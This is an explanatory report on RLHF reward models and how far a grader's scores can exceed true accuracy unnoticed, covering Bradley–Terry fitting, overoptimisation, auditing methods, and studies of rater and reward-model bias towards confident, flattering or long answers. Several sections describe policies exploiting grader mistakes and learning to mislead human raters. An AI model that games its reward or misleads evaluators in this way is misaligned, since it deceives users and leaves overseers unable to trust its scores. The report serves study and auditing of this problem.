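# How far reward models can drift from accuracy without being detected

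## How a reward model is trained, and what an undetected gap means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much human raters would like the answer. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models because they cannot hire enough people to read everything a language model writes during training. They collect a limited set of human judgements, train the reward model to reproduce them, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

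The reward model's score stands in for what the developers want, which on factual questions is mostly a right answer. But a confident, fluent answer can score well even when it is wrong. If enough wrong answers score well, the average score makes the language model look more accurate than it is. How large this overstatement can get, and whether someone who did not build the reward model could find it, depend a good deal on how the scores are produced.

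RLHF is now one of several components of this training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026). In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward answers that a program checks, without a model of human preferences. They use reward models where no such check exists, and some combine the two methods. For example, the training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ends with a stage that mixes checked answers and preference scores. Some developers also prompt a second language model to act as a judge. In this report, a grader is any automatic scorer of this sort, whether a reward model or a judge. The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the language model being trained.

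### From comparisons to scores

Raters usually compare answers instead of scoring them. A rater reads a prompt with two or more answers and says which is better, which is much easier than writing a good answer. The training method OpenAI used for InstructGPT became standard around the time of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

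The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links these choices to scores. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores 1 point higher, about 88% if A scores 2 points higher, and about 95% if A scores 3 points higher. The difference between the scores is the natural logarithm of the predicted odds that a rater picks A.

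Training adjusts the network to fit these predictions to the raters' choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If the preferred answer leads by 1, the penalty is about 0.31; if it trails by 1, the penalty is about 1.31. Training reduces the penalty by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged.

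### From scores to a new policy

Once the reward model exists, developers optimise the policy against it. In the reinforcement learning version the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from ordinary text, so developers subtract a penalty for distance from the policy as it was before (the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$). The objective is

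$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $\beta$ a number that the developers choose. The KL divergence in the last term is an average over the answers the optimised policy writes: for each one, take the logarithm of how much more likely it has become. The unit is the nat. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model learned its scores. The second reason matters more for accuracy, because far from its training data a reward model's scores are guesses.

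The objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as their starting point:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimised policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of that answer are about 22,000 to 1. If the penalty is weak enough, a reward model that slightly overrates a wrong answer can therefore determine which answer users see.

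Best-of-n reaches a similar result without changing any weights. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, the grader scores them all, and the system shows only the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the distance between the chosen answers and the reference policy as $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats. That comes to 0.6 nats for four answers, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand.

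Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change which answer is picked as long as the order stays the same. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues for similar reasons that a reward model need only rank answers correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and as Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models that rank every pair alike can still lead to different policies.

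### Correct, approved, highly scored

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. Correctness is whether the answer is right according to a source we have reason to trust, such as untimed experts or an answer key. A verdict from such a source is a true label. Approval is whether a human rater with only a few minutes accepts the answer. The grader's score is a prediction of approval. Developers want correct answers, but they pay raters to say which answers they accept, and then train the model to raise the grader's score.

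Wen and colleagues compared correctness, human raters' verdicts and an automated grader's verdicts on a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests, 34 on average. Raters had ten minutes per program and mostly relied on two or three easy tests of their own. The grader imitated them with a simple rule, passing any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set. Its verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, almost as well as one rater's correlated with another's (0.63). The raters' verdicts correlated with correctness at 0.49. So a grader can imitate raters about as well as another person would, even when the raters' verdicts are a mediocre guide to correctness.

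Errors can enter between correctness and approval, or between approval and the score. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, has a simple model of how raters go wrong. The log-odds of a rater's choice are

$$\ell = \eta + a\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better one answer is on full reflection, $a$ is how much attention the rater gives to the difference, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, for instance towards a familiar format. Take an invented case in which the right answer is better by 3. With full attention ($a = 1$), 95% of raters choose it. If the error in the other answer is hard to spot and $a$ falls to 0.1, only 57% do. Add a default of 0.5 in favour of the wrong answer, which happens to look more polished, and the share drops to 45%. The majority now prefers the wrong answer.

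A Bradley–Terry reward model treats a vote of 57 to 43 as a sign that the two answers are nearly equally good. Xing points out that a comparison can be hard either because the answers are close or because the difference between them is hidden, and the votes look the same in both cases. Collecting more votes does not help, because Xing proves that for any set of true rewards, some pattern of defaults would produce exactly the votes that the developers collected. Some evidence suggests that real votes have the uneven structure Xing's model predicts. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two language models, Xing finds cycles in the votes that are larger than chance would produce and that no single score per language model can reproduce. Cycles can also arise when voters have different tastes, so this is stronger evidence against the single score than for inattention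 as the cause.

OpenAI ran into this problem in its early work on summaries, when its models produced text that raters liked but the researchers thought fairly poor. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, warned that testing a model on the same raters who trained it can show that it fits their judgements, but not whether those judgements "capture what we really care about". Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving their raters detailed instructions and constant feedback, which got them to agree with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Careful management can evidently bring raters' judgements close to the researchers' own, at least on a task where the researchers can judge the answers themselves.

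Fitting a reward model to raters' choices can introduce errors even when most raters are right. Xing gives an example with three answers, where A is the best and C the worst. In one version, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because C's fault is obvious only next to B. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair is compared 100 times, A wins 120 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 128, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

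Reward models also make ordinary prediction errors. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the raters who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better. These figures measure agreement on preferences, so they could be just as high if the raters preferred wrong answers and the reward models scored those same answers highly.

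### Putting scores and accuracy on one scale

Measuring how far rated quality exceeds accuracy requires subtracting one from the other, which raw reward scores do not allow. Accuracy is a share of answers between 0 and 100%, while a reward score has no fixed zero. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average human-written reference summary, Ouyang and colleagues at the average demonstration by their contractors, and Gao and colleagues at the average answer of the policy before optimisation. A score of 0 does not mean "wrong" in any of these cases. The zero can also differ between prompts, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. A 4 on a history question and a 2 on a chemistry question therefore do not show that the history answer is better.

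The unit of the scores is hardly more fixed. In a freshly fitted model, a lead of 1 means a 73% preference, but that measures how lopsided the raters' vote is, and inattentive raters make it less lopsided. Researchers also rescale the scores as needed, as Gao and colleagues did before comparing reward models. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

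A grader's scores can be converted into either pass/fail verdicts or probabilities that an answer is correct. A language model acting as judge can give a verdict directly, but with a reward model someone has to choose the score an answer needs to pass. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that it is hard to set a pass mark people can trust when scores are only relative. It therefore trains the grader on labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" as well as on comparisons, which ties the scale to an external standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes converting scores into probabilities with an extra calibration layer on top of the reward model. Fitting that layer requires answers whose correctness is already known, as does any principled choice of pass mark.

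With verdicts in hand, the gap is rated quality minus accuracy on the same set of answers. If $v_i$ is 1 when the grader passes answer $i$ and 0 when it fails it, and $c_i$ is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, then over $N$ answers

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (v_i - c_i)$$

With calibrated scores, the probability takes the place of $v_i$. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions as follows.

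| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of 100 answers, 70 are correct and the grader passes 80, so the gap is 10 points. This equals the 14 wrong answers that passed minus the 4 correct ones that failed. Because the two kinds of error cancel, a grader that passed 15 wrong answers and failed 15 correct ones would have a gap of zero despite being wrong on 30 of the 100. If human raters approve 76 of the same answers, 6 of the 10 points come from the raters (76 against 70) and the grader adds the other 4 (80 against 76).

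The gap also depends on the pass mark. Raising the mark until only 60 answers pass changes the gap to minus 10, even though the answers and scores stay the same. A developer could pick the mark that makes the gap exactly zero on a test set, and that zero would then give no information about the grader. A gap that opens later, as the policy learns to score well and the mark stays fixed, would be informative.

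### What an outside auditor can see

In the example, someone knew which answers were correct. An outside auditor, such as a regulator, customer or independent researcher, often doesn't. How much of the gap they can find depends on the evidence they have. Most situations fall into one of four levels of access.

| What the auditor has | In the example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 80 passes, 20 fails | Accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100% |
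| Scores from several graders | A second grader disagrees on 12 answers | The two graders make at least 12 errors between them; on the other 88 answers both could be wrong |
| Scores and some true labels | Experts check 25 answers drawn at random | The gap on this set, within a margin of error; any other set of answers |
| All of these on the optimised policy's own answers | The same checks on fresh answers after training | Sampling error and mistakes in the labels |

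A gap is undetected at a given level if the auditor's evidence there would look the same with or without it, so no statistic computed from that evidence could reveal it. For example, an auditor who sees only 80 passing scores cannot tell whether the policy was right all 80 times or never. An auditor who misses a 3-point gap because experts checked only 25 answers is in a better position, since more labels would reveal it.

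The last level is separate because optimisation changes the answers. Auditors usually test a grader on a fixed set of prompts and answers, called the audit distribution. Training against the grader pushes the policy towards whatever the grader overrates, and the different answers it then writes form the policy-induced distribution. Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when developers correct a reward model for one bias, such as favouring long answers. They prove that a correction that works and one that makes the policy worse can look identical on the audit distribution, even to an auditor who knows the true reward of every answer there.

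True labels have to come from a better source than the raters whose errors are in question. A developer who quickly reads a few dozen answers and finds them convincing has only collected more approval. Wen and colleagues warn that such spot checks may miss this kind of error, because developers are human too. The check adds little to the scores an auditor already has unless the reader has the time and knowledge to find the mistakes.

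## Three views of how serious the hidden gap is

Researchers agree that graders make mistakes but disagree about how much those mistakes matter once developers optimise a policy against the grader. Some think that optimisation effectively searches for the grader's mistakes, and that tests on fixed answers cannot rule out that it has found them. Others think the gap grows predictably, so developers can keep it small with enough preference data, limited optimisation and a grader with access to the relevant evidence. A third group, mostly statisticians, treats the grader as a biased instrument whose bias can be estimated from a sample of true labels.

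To compare these views, suppose a grader scores answers sensibly unless they contain a convincing but made-up quotation. Those answers are always wrong, but the grader gives them the highest scores. On average, the reference policy writes one of them in every thousand answers. An auditor who tests the grader on 100 of the policy's answers has a 90% chance of seeing none, and will then conclude that the grader is sound. If the developer then uses best-of-1000, at least one of the thousand answers will contain a made-up quotation on 63% of prompts, and users will see that wrong answer.

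### Optimisation as a search for mistakes

The grader in the example is wrong on only 0.1% of ordinary answers, but best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answers, and overrated answers are more likely than others to be among them. Reinforcement learning can make overrated answers even more common. A policy that began by making up a quotation in one answer out of a thousand could end by making one up in almost every answer.

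A 2025 theorem by Lukas Fluri and colleagues supports the general point. As Lamparth and colleagues summarise it, a low average error in the reward model does not in general guarantee low regret, where regret is the true reward a policy gives up compared with the best policy available.

Lamparth and colleagues' own theorem, about corrections that look sound on the audit distribution, is part of the same argument. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together in answers, so a policy that can no longer raise its score by writing more may raise it by sounding more confident. The next round of corrections then starts with a bias that nobody has noticed.

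Mistakes are also harder to detect when they fool people as well as the reward model. Wen and colleagues describe a summarising model from 2017 that was trained on ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference summary. Its summaries scored well but were barely readable, so anyone who looked at them could reject them. An answer that exploits a reward model trained on human judgements may fool people too. Wen and colleagues report that RLHF substantially raised human approval of their models' answers but barely improved correctness.

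### Limited optimisation and better graders

Developers can choose how much to optimise, and those who hold the second view think developers can learn how much is safe with a given grader. In the example, users see a made-up quotation on 63% of prompts if the developer uses best-of-1000, but on 0.4% if the developer uses best-of-4.

They can do so because the damage has followed a regular pattern in experiments. Gao and colleagues found that true reward first rises and then falls as optimisation continues, and that a simple formula chosen from best-of-n results up to n = 1,000 also described the results up to n = 60,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the distance a policy may safely move from the reference policy grows with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would support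 about 2.3 more nats, roughly the difference between choosing among 100 answers and choosing among 1,000. Further optimisation therefore requires much more data, but the relationship gives developers a rule for when to stop. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also notes that quality falls especially when the reward model has learned from little preference data.

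To gather evidence for these laws, both groups used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward, because human judgements are expensive. Their curves therefore measure how far one reward model drifts from another. If the larger model also overrates confident wrong answers, the curves miss that drift away from correctness. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

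In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the study by Wen and colleagues. In one task, the policy answered questions about a long story, and the reward model scored the answers without access to the story. It therefore could not tell a right answer from a well-argued wrong one, so the policy earned no extra reward for being right. The policy also usually got too little of the story to work out the answer. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll supplied the missing text and switched to a newer language model, training made the policy more accurate. They argue that a policy has little incentive to mislead when it can earn so much reward by being truthful.

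Chandna, Fluri and Carroll agree that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. But they think the original study greatly inflated the size of the effect in ordinary training with paid annotators. Their evidence is partial, because they reran one of the study's experiments and did not repeat its tests with people.

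Some of a grader's mistakes may help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses which answers become more likely during training, and finds that scoring mediocre answers too low can speed up learning by steering the policy away from them and towards better ones. Counting a grader's mistakes can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it.

### A biased instrument

The statisticians think the cause of the mistakes doesn't matter for measuring the gap. Suppose the auditor in the example draws a random sample of 100 answers that users actually see, and experts check them. The experts will find about 63 made-up quotations, so the auditor can estimate the gap at 63 points, give or take about 9. The auditor doesn't need to know in advance that quotations are the problem, or how the grader works. Optimisation may have made the gap large, but a large gap is easier to find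 in a random sample.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. It makes an estimate from a machine's predictions on a large set of cases, measures the predictions' average error on a smaller set with true labels, and subtracts that error from the estimate. The method assumes nothing about the machine. Poor predictions save less labelling, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that they fail to improve efficiency "rather than compromising validity". Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, extend the guarantee to language models that judge other models' answers.

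Statisticians also point out that the gap depends on the policy being graded as well as on the grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. A policy that is right half the time gets a pass rate of 60% from this judge, which is 10 points too high. A policy that is right 95% of the time gets 87%, which is 8 points too low. So the same judge can overrate a weak policy and underrate a strong one, even if nobody has optimised anything against the judge.

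The guarantee has two conditions. In the basic version, the labelled answers must come from the same distribution as the answers in question. An auditor who labels the reference policy's answers therefore estimates the gap before training, which was 0.1 points in the example. The labels must also be correct, and Lee and colleagues assume that human verdicts are. If the people who check the answers miss made-up quotations as often as the grader does, the method will give a gap of zero with a small margin of error.

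### Where the views fit together

The three views conflict less than they seem to, partly because they answer different questions. A theorem that a reward model with low average error can produce a bad policy does not show how often this happens, and a smooth curve in one set of experiments does not guarantee that the next grader will follow it. This is why Fluri's work can support both of the first two views. He led the work showing that low error does not guarantee a good policy, and he is one of the critics who think the best-known measurement of the harm is inflated. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of how evaluations fail, takes a similar middle position, treating the divergence between score and target as something to measure in each case and not as a certain result of stronger optimisation.

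The pessimists and the statisticians also recommend much the same test. Lamparth and colleagues prove that evaluators can tell a successful repair from a harmful one if they examine the true rewards of the optimised policy's own answers and track biases other than the one they corrected. A statistician would draw the labelled sample from those same answers. The laws that Gao and colleagues found include the eventual fall in true reward, so they don't justify optimising without limit.

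A developer could act on all three views by stopping optimisation early, distrusting results measured on a fixed set of answers, and paying experts to label a sample of the final policy's answers. This would be expensive because training changes the answers, so the developer would need new labels after every round. Good labels are also slow to collect on the hard questions where graders are least reliable. Researchers still disagree about how much of this checking developers can safely skip, and the answer depends on five questions.

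### The questions that divide them

One question is whether graders favour confidence over correctness. If a grader's mistakes are scattered at random, picking the highest-scoring answers usually still brings an improvement, though a smaller one than the scores indicate. If the mistakes mostly favour a confident tone, the policy can raise its score on almost any prompt by adopting that tone. Related biases vary a good deal between graders. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, pairs of answers with equal content, and it chose the more elaborate one every time. Across 15 judges, they found this bias strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that one of the stronger judges it tested still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers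 swapped places. Neither result is about a preference for confidence itself.

A regular curve helps developers only if they can tell where they are on it, and the gap can grow quickly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which a reward model learned to predict a stronger expert model's scores. The policy overoptimised against it within 200 training steps. Updating the reward model brought its scores back into line with the expert's, but the policy overoptimised just as quickly against each new version. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was much more robust to overoptimisation, so the speed depends partly on how developers train the reward model.

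Wen and colleagues agree with their critics that ordinary training could produce a large gap, but they disagree about whether it already has. The answer depends on how closely the experiments resemble what companies do, and especially on whether withholding the source text from the grader is a mistake in the set-up or a fair way to model a rater who has no time to read it.

Whether fixed tests reveal the gap matters to anyone who chooses a reward model from a published ranking. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents a widely used set of such tests, reports that its results are a good guide for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, it describes a high score as necessary but not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on the policy and the training method. Lamparth and colleagues make the stronger claim that no improvement to a fixed test could solve this problem. *When Errors Can Be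 Beneficial* takes a position between these two. It finds that measures that weight mistakes by the harm they would do in training usually predict the result better than plain accuracy does.

Estimates of the gap can be unreliable when there are few true labels, or none. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labels, because with very few, correcting for the judge's errors can do worse than ignoring the judge. Measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another saves labels, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can produce a confident conclusion that the worse of two models is better.

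Drift looks harder to detect with no labels at all. Xu and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons by a judge can separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for a feature such as length, unless the auditor makes a further assumption or shows the judge the same content in two styles. Using several judges does not solve the problem either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, majority votes improved accuracy less than they would have if the judges had erred independently, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

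## Whether raters and reward models favour confident answers over correct ones

A confident wrong answer can outscore a hesitant right one because raters prefer it, or because the reward model doesn't match raters' preferences. The main experiments on raters date from 2023 and 2024, and the tests of newer reward models date from 2025 and 2026.

### What crowdworkers miss in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to assess news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by five language models. Some prompts began with a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and others with one to be cautious and uncertain. One group marked errors, a second rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive the text was. The researchers then marked errors in 300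 of the 1,500 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Hidden instruction | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the outputs by number of errors in the reverse order to the researchers, reporting the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid 60 pence for a pair of outputs. At the median rate of just over £13 an hour, 60 pence pays for less than three minutes of work.

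These error rates are rough. The 300 outputs covered five styles, so each style had about 60, and the 24.6% represents about 14 outputs. Crowdworkers marked errors at a rate 22 points below the researchers' on assertive text and 5 points below on cautious text. That 17-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. The researchers also knew what they were testing for, and they describe their own marks as not strictly unbiased.

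Assertiveness correlated 0.68 with rated quality. Hosking and colleagues say it is hard to tell which causes which, since readers may see an answer as more assertive because it is good. The hidden instructions provide some evidence that tone affects ratings, because they changed the tone on purpose and the cautious outputs got the lowest quality ratings. But they also changed the content, and the models refused 24% of requests under the cautious instruction, up from 3.5% with no instruction.

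Two other results suggest that crowdworkers judge facts partly by general impression. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, a factual error lowered the quality rating much less than a refusal did. Crowdworkers also rated some answers written for a different prompt. They rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the facts had not changed.

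Averaging over more raters cancels out their mistakes only if they err in different directions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that inconsistent raters tend to skew in the same direction. When they removed the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Harm is a question of values, though, and the researchers expect judgements to be more consistent where one answer is clearly better than the other.

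### A penalty for doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters penalised doubt but did not reward added certainty. It compared hedged text ("I'm not sure, maybe"), strengthened text ("I'm 100% certain") and plain statements in four preference datasets. Raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than strengthened text. If anything, they preferred plain text to strengthened text, choosing it 9% more often.

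An experiment with 25 people suggests that added certainty doesn't increase people's reliance on an answer because a plain sentence already sounds sure. Zhou and colleagues showed participants trivia questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on the model about 90% of the time whether the opening was plain or expressed added certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extended this work to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and again found that models were overconfident and that people relied on them too much.

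Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on the four datasets, a small open model from the OpenAssistant project. Its mean scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengthened ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. This order is close to the raters' own, but the gaps are far larger. The raters mildly preferred plain statements to hedged ones, whereas the model's 5.9-point gap between them means odds of about 360 to 1 by the Bradley–Terry formula.

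Those distances are weak evidence. The researchers gave the reward model a question about a capital city and a bare opening such as "I think it's", with no city after it. Raters seldom see such fragments, so the reward model had little basis for scoring them. The order of the scores is better evidence, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey, cites later work that found a bias towards high-certainty answers in another reward model.

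### Cues that are partly right

Marking down a hedged answer is often sensible. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that language models were wrong 64.0% of the time when they hedged without being asked to, and 40.2% of the time when they did not hedge. If errors are independent, then when exactly one of a hedged and an unhedged answer is right, it is the unhedged one 73% of the time. A grader that cannot check the facts should therefore score the unhedged answer about 1 point higher on the Bradley–Terry scale, and would be less accurate if it ignored the hedge.

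In the same data, 75.3% of the wrong answers already had no hedge. If training a policy against that grader removes the hedges from the rest, those answers will score higher without becoming correct, and the gap between rated quality and accuracy will grow. Hedging will also stop being a useful cue, because the policy will no longer hedge when it is unsure.

Agreement with the user is another such cue. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from those features. It got 71.3% of held-out choices right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data.

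Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, as judged by GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues then used the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, to pick the best of many sampled answers. These answers were less truthful than those the same model picked when the researchers began its prompt with a request for truthful answers. The model evidently held information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

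Later work suggests that raters are less fond of flattery than they had seemed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, separating cases where the user's claim was valid from those where it was not. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. Users are often right, and in those cases a reward model that ignored agreement would lose a useful clue.

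Answer length is the clearest example of how much a reward model can depend on one cue. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies against reward models built from three datasets, then compared the scores of answers of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between long answers to open questions, only 2% of the gain in reward remained when length was held roughly constant, and the rest came from writing longer answers. The share that remained was 27% on synthetic conversations and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

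Singhal and colleagues also replaced the WebGPT reward model with a formula based only on length. The policy trained on that formula did almost as well as the one trained on the real reward model, beating the starting model in 56% of comparisons against 58%. Language models judged these comparisons and, as Singhal and colleagues point out, may themselves favour long answers.

One way to reduce a reward model's preference for longer answers is to balance the preference data, so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and score, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Most of what the model had learned about the raters was that they liked longer answers. Another intervention cut the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 with accuracy at 62.5%, so reducing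 the correlation does not always reduce accuracy.

Balancing can also do harm. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which it more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters want a long answer. Because length, confidence and flattery often occur together, some newer test sets try to measure them separately. JudgeBiasBench, which *BiasReducer* (2026) uses to evaluate reward models, has separate subsets for assertiveness, sycophancy and length.

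### What reward models add to the raters' bias

To separate the raters' bias from the reward model's, researchers need evaluations of the same answers from both. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used pairs in which one answer was a rewrite that exaggerated a single feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on a public preference dataset called Skywork, then scored the pairs.

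The graders disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness. People slightly disliked the exaggerated features on average (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). Raters therefore cannot fully explain why a reward model overrates jargon.

The raters behind the Skywork training data slightly favoured jargon. When only one of two answers contained it, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this preference is worth less than 0.2 points, which other differences between two ordinary answers would usually outweigh. In an edited pair, however, the answers are otherwise nearly equal, so even a gap that small can decide the result. People split their votes on such pairs, but a reward model scores the same answer higher every time, which may partly explain why a faint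 preference in the data looks so strong in the model. This matters for training because a policy can learn that adding jargon to the same answer slightly raises its score.

Flattery was different, because the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, roughly half the time. The language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues prompted to act as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it 75–85% of the time. Replacing a reward model with a prompted judge could therefore make this bias worse, although all three judges are now old. The study did not examine expressed confidence.

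### Hedged right answers against direct wrong ones

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how expressed confidence affects the scores given by five open reward models. These included the model that then led the RewardBench 2 ranking and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. The questions came from four sets covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and assorted reasoning tasks. For each question, the study compared the scores of short answers beginning "The answer is" with those of short answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

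They also repeated the earlier tests of agreement and length. For agreement, they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions the reward model got right without one. For length, they compared a wrong solution to a mathematics problem with a correct one, which was either about as long or padded to more than twice the length.

| Reward model | Prefers a hedged right answer to a direct wrong one | Points lost because of the hedge | Sides with the user's wrong suggestion | Prefers a concise right solution to a wrong one | Prefers a padded right solution to a wrong one |
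|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 40% | 9 | 63% | 50% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28% | 31 | 43% | 79% | 68% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53% | 23 | 24% | 85% | 71% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% | 23 | 58% | 81% | 56% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46% | 27 | 31% | 75% | 68% |

The first column, an average over the four question sets, comes closest to measuring whether reward models favour confident answers over correct ones. Skywork-Llama-8B, which leads the ranking, scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 46% of the time. Without the hedge, which was one short phrase, it would have picked the right answer 27 percentage points more often.

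The hedge reduced accuracy by more points in the newer reward models than in the 2023 OpenAssistant model. This does not show that the bias has grown, because the OpenAssistant model was close to guessing on these questions even without the hedge and so had little accuracy to lose.

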